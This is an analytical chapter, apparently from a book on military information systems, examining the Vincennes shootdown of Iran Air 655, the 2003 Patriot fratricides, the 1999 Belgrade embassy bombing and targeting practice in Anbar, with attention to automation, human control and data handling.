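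Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, describes how five psychologists who had read the inquiry's report told Congress that stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Congress gave them the money they requested to study decisions under stress, and researchers in the new programme then used the Vincennes as their example.

Roberts also quotes a medical report, as given in Rogers's memoir, that called it "highly implausible" that five or more people could share the same distortion. Rogers had a reputation to defend, and Fogarty may not have used these findings, since he signed his report on 28 July and the visit Roberts describes ended on 7 August. The objection also assumes that the five judged separately. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wasn't sure that they had, and people who share a voice circuit can easily pick up the same mistake.

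Some of the crew's memories may date from after the launch. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get the number out of his mind. Fogarty worked out that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Nobody can check what the crew said to each other at the time, because the ship recorded its outside radio channels but not its internal voice circuits. Analysts also could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had called up on their displays. Fogarty asked Iran for the flight recorder but did not receive it, and he finished his investigation in under four weeks. By then, newspapers had published a false version of events. In *Focus on Aegis Electronic System* (1988), a RAND analyst working from the Pentagon's first description told the Los Angeles Times that the flight "looked for all the world like an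 attack profile".

### A second aircraft

Rogers had a different theory, and Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, tested it in her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). She plotted the altitudes and speeds that witnesses remembered against the recorded ones and concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

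The track numbers could have caused the confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while the Sides, which shared its radar picture with the cruiser, used 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and switched to 4131 without alerting anyone. The number 4474 then went to an American naval aircraft descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who typed in 4474 to check the airliner would have seen the naval aircraft's altitude, correctly displayed as falling.

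Fogarty's timeline offers some support for the theory. At 10:22 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 doing 445 and 450 knots, whereas the airliner was doing about 380. But the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not 7,800, and it was 110 miles away, which should have looked wrong to anyone expecting an attacker at close range. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does little to answer a theory about 4474. Dotterway relied partly on interviews with Rogers. *The Vincennes Incident* (1995), which she later wrote with Roberts, presents the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

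Those who try to explain the imagined descent assume that it made a difference, but Fogarty's superiors were divided on whether it did. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway at an unidentified aircraft that was heading straight for him during a battle and not answering. Rogers's behaviour fits Crist's view better, since he had let the aircraft pass the point where he had said he would shoot, and he later listed the descent among his reasons for firing.

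### Rochlin on the loss of control

Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, rejected stress as an explanation. He argued that battles are always stressful and confusing, so a warship that cannot identify aircraft in those conditions has failed as a weapon, however well its electronics work. He thought the inquiry had focused on whether Rogers was to blame when it should have asked how the information reaching him had become so wrong. Rochlin attributed the failure to the whole combination of crew, machines, training and command.

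Rochlin based his account on a distinction between management and control. Someone managing a situation accepts that part of it will stay uncertain and keeps adjusting, like an outfielder running under a fly ball, while someone controlling it fits incoming information into a model that is supposed to cover everything and acts on the result. On aircraft carriers, Rochlin and his colleagues had watched officers combine reports from many sources into a single picture of the battle, which sailors call "having the bubble". Rochlin found little sign of this in the record of the Vincennes. The officer who might have held that picture was busy with the gunboats, and Rogers was by then only approving or refusing a shot. Rochlin argued that because the crew had prepared for control, they reacted within the script they were already following.

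Rochlin's best evidence is the Sides, an older kind of ship with simpler equipment, 18 miles away. Its captain watched the same airliner, judged it harmless and turned his attention elsewhere shortly before the Vincennes fired. But the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and past the Sides, and the Sides was not in a gunfight, so Rochlin is wrong to say the two ships faced "precisely the same circumstances". Communication aboard the Sides was also imperfect. Two of the crew recognised the regular pilgrim flight and one remembered reporting it, but the officer they reported to did not recall hearing them.

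The comparison shows that a crew could read this aircraft correctly with less technology, but not that Aegis accounted for the difference. Rochlin's observations on carriers, which come from training exercises, don't establish that either. His explanation also leaves engineers less to fix than Fogarty's did, because an altitude display, though easy to add, would not by itself have given anyone the bubble.

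### Ding on how the Navy bought its software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, looks for the cause of the shootdown more than a decade before it happened, at the company that designed Aegis. He writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that studies of military accidents have mostly followed one of two theories. Proponents of "normal accidents" theory argue that complicated systems whose parts react quickly on one another will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" answer that experienced crews who learn from mistakes can run such systems safely. Both groups concentrate on systems already in service, long after most of the decisions that affect safety were made.

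Ding blames the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which officials first fix the requirements and contractors then design, build and test the product in sequence. Operators don't see the product until near the end, when changing a display they find confusing may cost too much. Programmers also miss some hazards because they don't know how crews will use the system. Ding makes the same argument about the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

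Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe about Aegis. Jaffe worked for the contractor, RCA, in the mid-1970s and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. He wanted the displays to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He recalls that the Navy's part in the design was to review a written specification and come back for one meeting of a few hours. Ding also cites Congress's auditors, who did their interviews before the shootdown and so could not have been influenced by it. They reported that crews in the Aegis trials could work out roughly where and when the mock attacks would come. Ding notes that Fogarty's report never mentions RCA.

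Jaffe was recalling an argument from nearly fifty years before. Ding acknowledges in a footnote that his managers worried about space on the display, about giving operators too much to read, and about whether the radar measured height precisely enough to calculate a rate of climb. In this case an operator's experience did reach the designers, through Jaffe, but he lost the argument. If Dotterway is right about the second aircraft, Jaffe's indicator would have made matters worse by confirming to anyone who typed in the old number that the aircraft was coming down.

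The waterfall method was also normal for military software. It may well have made accidents more likely across the fleet, but it can't explain why this crew fired on an airliner when other Aegis crews did not. An explanation of that still has to include the gunboats, the parked aircraft's code and the shouting.

### The case for more automation

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This is a serious argument for giving machines more of the work. Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code throughout, and every false report reached Rogers through a person. Simple software could have compared successive altitudes and displayed the word "ascending", as Crowe suggested afterwards. A more capable program could also have matched the flight against the timetable, allowing for a late departure.

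The effect of automation depends largely on which part of the work the machine takes over. If the crew had instead automated the firing decision, using the 20-mile limit that Rogers had announced, the missiles would have left about a minute and a half sooner. Better data would not have identified the aircraft either. Crowe pointed out that Aegis had never been able to recognise aircraft types, and Iranian military pilots were known to use civilian codes and fly along airline routes. A crew with perfect information would still have seen an unidentified aircraft, silent and climbing, coming towards them at six miles a minute. Either Rogers or whoever wrote the program would have had to decide how much weight to give the climb.

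## The Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew, after the system had reported incoming missiles that did not exist. The first mistake came from the computers, whereas on the Vincennes fifteen years earlier, people had misread an aircraft that the computers were tracking correctly.

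### How a battery decides to fire

The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 as a defence against aircraft and later upgraded it to hit short-range ballistic missiles. A battery's radar scans the sky, and its computer classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether its transponder answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Two operators in a van see the results as symbols on a screen, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

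*Patriot Wars* (2017) is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence how the computer reaches a decision.

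The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not complete the steps of such an engagement in time. The Army was confident in automatic mode after the war. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, though he calls them anecdotal.

### The Tornado

The Tornado, the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait, had just begun to descend. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

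Several safeguards had already failed. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the types Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the air traffic. The planners of the return routes had not allowed for where the Patriots were.

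The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the launch. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted mode, but the battery had never loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power fault had disabled the transponder completely.

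The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley has put it at less than ten seconds, though they may be timing different things. The difference matters because a minute might have been long enough to radio the neighbouring battery. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they thought a missile was heading for their own radar, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their one check, for an IFF reply, added little because the computer had already used the missing reply in classifying the aircraft as a missile.

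### The F-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some units kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to look again before firing. The arrangement failed within two weeks, when a Patriot hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F-18 near Karbala as he flew back to his carrier from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns.

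By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had made the radar report a ballistic missile where there was none. The tactical director at battalion headquarters only wanted to prepare when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft instead.

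US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command said one battery had mistaken the jet for a missile and alerted the headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile too. Their agreement made all three "increasingly confident", and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

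These versions conflict on whether the radar was tracking the jet or a phantom, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley himself had written in 2007 that the system misclassified the F-18. The full inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders can't determine which version is correct. In either version, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first if it came from the same interference or from the expectation the first report had created.

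### Two out of eleven

The Army Research Laboratory counted eleven targets that American Patriot units engaged during the invasion, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The much-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18% comes from this count, but it is imprecise because eleven is a very small number. Without the F-18, the rate would have been 10%, and if the eleven were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

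The percentage also depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those nine missiles. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. A system can identify friendly aircraft correctly almost every time and still fire a large share of its shots at them if they far outnumber hostile targets.

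The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It also thought that the system's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. But the first failing it listed was the encrypted IFF system, which had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

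### Hawley's two findings

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the incidents could happen, rather than have them dissected again. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate.

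Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls the first cause "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on people, and leave operators to do the rest. On Patriot, hardly anyone had worked out what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Trials had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers only partly fixed this, and information about it did not reach the training courses. The developers assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could.

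The other cause was misuse by crews, who relied on the automation more than its record justified. Hawley traces this overreliance to the Army, which taught crews to trust the system without question, drilled them in routines, and put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado used the system as the Army had taught them to, so "misuse" is an odd word for what they did.

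Hawley criticized his own profession just as harshly. He reviewed about twenty years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found much about controls and displays, but no mention of the Vincennes. When trials revealed problems with operators, officials tended to classify them as training issues to be fixed later, and then mostly didn't fix them. He also blamed the "irreversible waterfall" of military procurement, much as Ding did for Aegis.

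Hawley's explanation is plausible but broad. He lists "knowledgeable personnel" among his interviewees without saying whether they included anyone from the crews that fired. He describes the incidents as almost inevitable, a judgement that is easier to make in hindsight. He also had a theory before he began, having written a paper in 1992 that warned the Army against relying on automatic mode. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened", but Hawley did not publish a version until 2005, so readers can't compare the original warning with the events.

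### Why a person at the controls may change nothing

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the regulations call it. An operator can correct the computer only if he has information it hasn't already used and knows enough about how it classifies objects to suspect a mistake. Otherwise he will approve whatever it recommends, and the outcome will be the same as if the system had fired without him. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, so there was a human in the loop, but they had almost no grounds for deciding otherwise.

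The British board described that same crew as "fully trained". They had met the Army's standard, which included little practice at recognising false alarms. Hawley wants expertise, by which he means the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation. He thinks reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work.

Training also has limits. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) cite research suggesting that the more reliable an automated system is, the more harm it does when it fails. Simulators can give operators some of the practice they don't get on uneventful shifts, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of job, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.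 If he was right, his warning about badly trained crews may also apply to well-trained ones.

### What became of the reforms

In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended that the Army develop more expert crews and redesign the operators' role so that people, not the computer, made the firing decisions. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control.

The redesign made more progress. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. It replaced the improvised use of standby. If Hawley's account of the F-18 is right, Weapon Safe would probably have saved White, because making a launcher ready would no longer have been enough to fire it. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew consented to fire. The Army also tried out a larger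 battalion-level control centre, modelled on the one aboard Aegis cruisers, hoping to give decision-makers a better picture of the situation.

Training changed less. Hawley's team ran a demonstration with soldiers from a Patriot unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice on hard cases, and he reports good results. Afterwards units could buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its courses around the method. Hawley found a bureaucratic reason for this kind of inaction. The programme's manager has to produce a plan for fixing any hardware fault that a trial exposes, but evaluators can only report training faults to the commands responsible, which need not respond.

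According to Hawley, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 field trial of new Patriot software, and his team came under heavy pressure to approve the software with a promise of later fixes. In early 2017 he wrote that trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications and to handle incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in trials, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley is the main source for this account, and he had also recommended reforms that the Army only partly followed.

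The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the quickest reform. After White's death it forbade the batteries to fire at anything without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission, so the rule made friendly aircraft safer partly by giving up the defence against those missiles. Hawley points out that it was lucky no more enemy missiles came.

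### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019), the anthropologist who also studied drone crews, compares operators in such cases to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an accident in a highly automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and another reading misled the operators into shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers reported "human error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects to treating their actions apart from the instruments, the skipped maintenance and the managers who allowed it.

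The tactical director in the F-18 case looks like a good candidate for Elish's term. An Army board recommended that he receive a general's reprimand for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. The director's order had an effect on the machine that he didn't intend, and he had seconds to notice. But he could have aborted the missile, and the board believed he had enough evidence at the time to do so. Elish's term doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applies only once somebody has shown that the person had little control.

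Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted in White's case, and his father, a former combat pilot, told the press that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

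The moral crumple zone therefore fits little except the recommended reprimand. Central Command could protect Patriot's reputation without blaming an operator, by attributing the Tornado's loss to the British aircraft's faulty transponder and noting that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Clearing the crew was probably fair, but it left nobody answerable for those rules or for the classification criteria that the British board considered far too loose.

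### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

About 89 countries' armed forces use air-defence systems with some automation. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and examined four whose failures had brought down civilian or military aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling these weapons to passively supervising them, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". Armed forces came to treat this as normal without announcing a new standard. Diplomats debating autonomous weapons have mostly regarded air-defence systems as unproblematic, but Bode and Watts fear that accepting this reduced human role will undercut attempts to write "meaningful human control" into international law.

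Patriot's history supports part of this. Crews used a mode that the original guidance had told them to avoid, it seemed to work, and the Army grew used to it. Nobody appears to have decided in 1991 that people should matter less. American policy required "positive human control" throughout, but Hawley says that no one clearly defined it and that in practice a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

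The claim of a long decline is harder to establish. Hawley and colleagues describe anti-aircraft gun crews putting up a "curtain of steel" and firing at whatever threatened them, which was hardly careful deliberation. The armed forces also responded to what happened in 2003. The Air Force withdrew permission to fire, and the Army added Weapon Safe. Bode and Watts count such changes as tactical because they prompted no rethinking of whether to keep automating. Their close studies all examine failures, so they can't show how often operators have caught a machine's mistake. Bode and Watts published the report with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and want a new treaty.

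Weapon Safe and the results of Hawley's demonstration are some evidence that training and design can restore control. Bode and Watts would require operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the system's output. Hawley's programme aimed at much the same abilities. They differ over how far training can succeed. Bode and Watts call it necessary but "not a panacea". Hawley has become nearly as pessimistic about supervision, yet he still wants highly automated defences against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm any crew trying to approve each shot.

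In such an attack, people would have to exercise most of their control beforehand, when they choose the mode, the classification criteria and the safe routes for their own aircraft. Bode and Watts consider this earlier control secondary and call the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use "decisive". The Tornado case fits their view poorly, because the crew in the van would probably never have had to decide whether to fire if a cockpit warning had shown that the transponder had failed, or if the criteria had been limited to Iraq's own missiles.

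## How target files were made in Kosovo and Iraq

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav armed forces. They had weeks to check the target, while the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had a few minutes at most to decide what was on their screens.

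### A street address and three maps

The embassy was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). George Tenet, the agency's director, explained the mistake to Congress in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but bombing it required coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997, but none of them showed the directorate.

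The officer therefore estimated its position with "intersection" and "resection", methods soldiers learn for navigating on land. Both fix an unknown position by drawing lines from known ones, as Hutchins's navigators did with their three bearings. Tenet said the results are only approximate and nobody should use them to aim bombs. The officer settled on a building about 300 metres from the right one.

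Reviewers then looked for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. The Chinese had moved their embassy in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, four miles from the new one. American officials had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases. Tenet said staff compiled the databases to track targets, so they paid little attention to embassies. Updating the records was also dull, thankless work that managers often cut first.

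The proposal went through three review meetings at the CIA, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file did not mark the location as an estimate, so reviewers at the American military's European headquarters and in Washington took it as established. They compared the file's coordinates with those a government mapping analyst had put in a database for the same target, a check that Tenet admitted was circular.

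Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who was a US Navy intelligence officer during the campaign, calls this circular reporting, in which a single claim comes back by several routes and looks like several confirmations. If each reviewer would notice nine wrong locations in ten, three working independently would miss only one in a thousand, but they would still miss one in ten if the second and third only looked up what the first had accepted. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay that draws on Lindsay's account, adds that NATO's commander had demanded 2,000 targets, which made it easy to justify almost any link to the Yugoslav government.

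Tenet thought that an accurate database would have prevented the bombing. It probably would have, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer had picked an ordinary office block, a perfect list of embassies would have made no difference. Reviewers could have caught either mistake by asking how the officer had worked out the location. (An outdated record mattered again in 2026, when American forces hit a school in Minab, Iran.)

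### The officer who telephoned

One intelligence officer had doubts. He came across the proposal by chance and remembered reading, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples that was handling the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course without passing it on. He did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

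When he got back on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the bombing was due that night. He couldn't reach the man he had spoken to before, and another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. Accounts of what was said next differ. Tenet says that the caller tried to explain that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The officers in Europe understood him to mean that it was another of the directorate's buildings, and so still a legitimate target. According to *Kill Chain*, he raised no specific concern when they asked him about the danger to civilians. He suspected that the building wasn't the headquarters but didn't know what it was, so the officers in Naples could accept his doubt without changing the plan.

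Tenet had reason to defend the CIA, and the New York Times reported in 1999 that many Chinese officials suspected the attack was deliberate. But much of his account embarrasses the agency, and its inspector general also found that the analyst's warnings had gone unheeded. The bombs hit what the crew aimed at. Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare* that advocates of precise weapons confuse hitting a designated target with identifying a legitimate one, and the Belgrade bombing is a clear example of the difference.

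### How a man became a slide

Eight years later the Navy called Lindsay up from the reserve and sent him to Anbar province in western Iraq. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes the headquarters of a special operations task force there, where he served from 2007 to 2008. SEALs, the Navy's commandos, led the unit of about 400 people. As "nonlethal effects officer", Lindsay coordinated relations with tribal leaders, civil projects and some intelligence work. In six months he followed more than 200 raids from the headquarters, and the unit took more than 300 prisoners.

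By then, local tribes in Anbar had turned against Al-Qaeda in Iraq, and violence had fallen to its lowest level since the war began. The 30,000 Marines responsible for the province were concentrating on security and reconstruction. The task force answered to a different chain of command and could choose its own missions, which were mostly raids.

In theory, each raid would lead to the next. Under the doctrine of "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze", a unit would locate a suspect, capture or kill him, then use his papers, phone and any answers he gave to find the people above him. The SEALs wanted to imitate this method, developed by the Joint Special Operations Command, a more secretive organisation with far greater resources.

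A name could come from an informant, an intercepted call, a tribal leader's tip or a list that another unit had left behind. The SEALs who ran informants had only recently retrained for the job. Their reports could be so vague (a man with a moustache and a long robe) that they fitted almost anyone. They asked mainly about suspects, and what they heard about local politics stayed in a separate computer system or went unrecorded. Technicians who handled intercepted calls removed details that might expose the source and sometimes disguised an intercept as an agent's report. As a result, an analyst with two reports might not be able to tell whether both came from the same phone call.

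Analysts then drew diagrams of who knew whom. A line marked "associated" might connect two conspirators, or a conspirator and his delivery boy. One analyst entered sheep as "persons" so that he could track the animals a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons. This worked for him but would have confused anyone else who searched the file. Finally, someone condensed the material into a PowerPoint "target intelligence package", which often introduced the target as "nefarious". The slide left out the gaps and guesses in the material behind it. Lindsay calls it a black box, an STS term for something that people use without looking inside.

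### Why nobody reopened the file

Once a man had a slide, analysts tracked his habits and waited for a "trigger", such as activity on his phone, that placed him at a particular house. This could take days of watching drone video. The video might show where he slept but not whether he had done anything. It still added to his file, and the effort already spent made him seem a more valuable target.

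Rank made it harder to object. The SEALs were "operators", while most analysts were lower-status "techs" who had joined the unit just before it deployed. Lindsay rarely saw operators silence anyone, but the techs censored themselves, partly because finding targets let them take part in the hunt.

The approval process didn't test the files much either. Subordinate units submitted their plans at the last minute, and if headquarters called the intelligence weak, they could answer that the raid would be good practice for their Iraqi partners. Commanders worried more about danger to their own men and about "dry holes", raids that found nobody and made it harder to borrow aircraft the next time. Catching the man on the slide counted as a "jackpot", whether or not he belonged on it. When a prisoner told the interrogators nothing useful, SEALs complained that the interrogators had failed to break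 him. They took the raid itself as evidence against him, reasoning that nobody would have risked lives for a man who knew nothing.

The headquarters spreadsheet of missions had no column for the target's name, so finding out how often the unit caught the people it was after would have required collecting records from several offices and reformatting them by hand. Lindsay writes that the top names on the list when he arrived were still there when he left.

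### Data friction

Lindsay explains much of this with "data friction", a term the historian Paul Edwards coined in a 2010 book on climate science for the time, energy and attention people spend collecting, checking, storing, moving and retrieving data. The task force's server held over a million files and gained 526 a day, half of them duplicates. The average file was ten folders deep. A new SEAL team arrived every six months, moved its predecessors' work into folders with names like "Rob's stuff", and produced much the same work again.

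More technology can increase this friction because each person's solution may become someone else's problem. An analyst who can't find a suitable field in a database types the important fact under "miscellaneous", where nobody else will look for it. Another uses a spreadsheet's layout to convey meaning, and other software can't read it. Headquarters can't make sense of its own files, so it orders a new report in a new format. Its three subordinate units already had to send it twenty kinds of regular report, often written by people who should have been out talking to Iraqis.

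Friction slowed some kinds of work more than others. People repaired the systems they used most, which were the ones that led to raids. For instance, they filed drone video under the target's code name, so a colleague could find footage of a suspect but not of a street. Planning an assault on a house was quick and well rehearsed, while finding out whether raids were turning a district against the Americans would have taken a separate research project. Lindsay concludes that the information systems amplified a preference for raids that the SEALs already had.

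Lindsay's article documents the SEALs' preference for raids well, but it is harder to establish that computers amplified it, since SEALs with a card index might have raided just as often. Lindsay mentions in passing that the unit's previous legal officer had used the rules of engagement to hold missions back, while her successor looked for ways to approve them. He doesn't say how many raids each stopped, but the contrast suggests that who reviewed a file may have mattered as much as how staff stored it.

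### What Lindsay could see and what he could publish

Almost everything outsiders know about the Vincennes, the Patriots and the Belgrade bombing comes from inquiries held after a disaster. Lindsay watched ordinary work in a period without any obvious scandal, and he recorded details no inquiry would have collected, such as the folder names and the complaints about interrogators. His colleagues knew that he was also a researcher. Naval Special Warfare Command, which oversees the SEALs, reviewed his article for secrets and removed nothing. He thinks it made no cuts because the secrecy rules cover official procedures and capabilities but not informal habits.

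Lindsay could not record conversations and left out the details of particular operations, so readers cannot follow one file from the first tip to the raid and judge whether the man was an insurgent. They don't hear from the prisoners either. Lindsay could not measure the raids' effect on the insurgency, but he suspects that it was small and that the raids may have helped insurgents recruit angry relatives. He also admits to a bias, as a reservist "tech" whose job was to promote the alternatives to raiding and who often lost the argument. A SEAL from the same headquarters might have written about the attacks that the raids prevented.

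The political scientist Stephen Biddle, who had spent time in other American headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, writes in Grauer, Biddle and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-9* (2021) that everything in Lindsay's account of the Anbar unit rang true. The account lacks a proper comparison, however. Grossman, in *Book Review*, agrees with a fellow reviewer, Derek Reveron, who wanted to see how conventional forces handled information in the same place. Lindsay does contrast the SEALs with the Marines, who moved among the population and could correct their information as they went. But the Marines had a different job and many times as many people, so simpler technology alone can't explain their better knowledge of the province.

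### When information technology helps

Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, places these cases in a wider theory that also covers successes. He argues that a system's value depends on how well the organisation using it fits the problem it faces. Some problems are "constrained", meaning that the enemy can do only a limited number of fairly predictable things, while others are ambiguous or keep changing. Organisations may run on shared rules and formats or let users improvise, so there are four combinations of problem and organisation.

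| | Shared rules and formats | Users improvise |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained problem** | "Managed practice": usually works well (Battle of Britain, 1940) | "Problematic practice": people get in each other's way (Belgrade, 1999) |
| **Ambiguous or changing problem** | "Insulated practice": the routine runs smoothly but loses touch with events (Anbar, 2007–08) | "Adaptive practice": users find solutions, at some cost in order and security (FalconView) |

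In the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force directed its fighters from the ground by combining radar with reports from about a thousand observation posts. It had prepared for years, and the German bombers attacked in roughly the way it had planned for. In the 1990s, Air National Guard pilots and programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote FalconView, mapping software for planning flights on ordinary personal computers. Beginners could learn it quickly, and because it wasn't secret, users could copy it and add their own tools. It spread while the official planning systems faltered. In 2005 Chinese hackers stole it, and the Pentagon tightened its control over such projects.

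Lindsay thinks none of the four combinations lasts. A system that works well gives the enemy a reason to behave differently, and the old routine no longer suits the new behavior. Users improvise until their separate solutions no longer work together, then managers impose order and the cycle starts again.

Biddle and another reviewer, Myriam Dunn Cavelty, object that Lindsay's cases illustrate this theory more than they test it. Biddle also asks how much good information handling matters compared with troop numbers, firepower or morale, which the book doesn't settle. The theory's categories can also be hard to apply. The Anbar unit counts as rule-bound because its raiding routine was fixed, yet its staff improvised nearly all their files. If scholars choose the label only after they know the outcome, no case can count against the theory. In Grauer and colleagues, Dunn Cavelty raises the deeper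 difficulty that armed forces change the situation they are trying to describe. For example, a man who joins the insurgency because SEALs humiliated his father confirms a picture of the district that was wrong before the raid.

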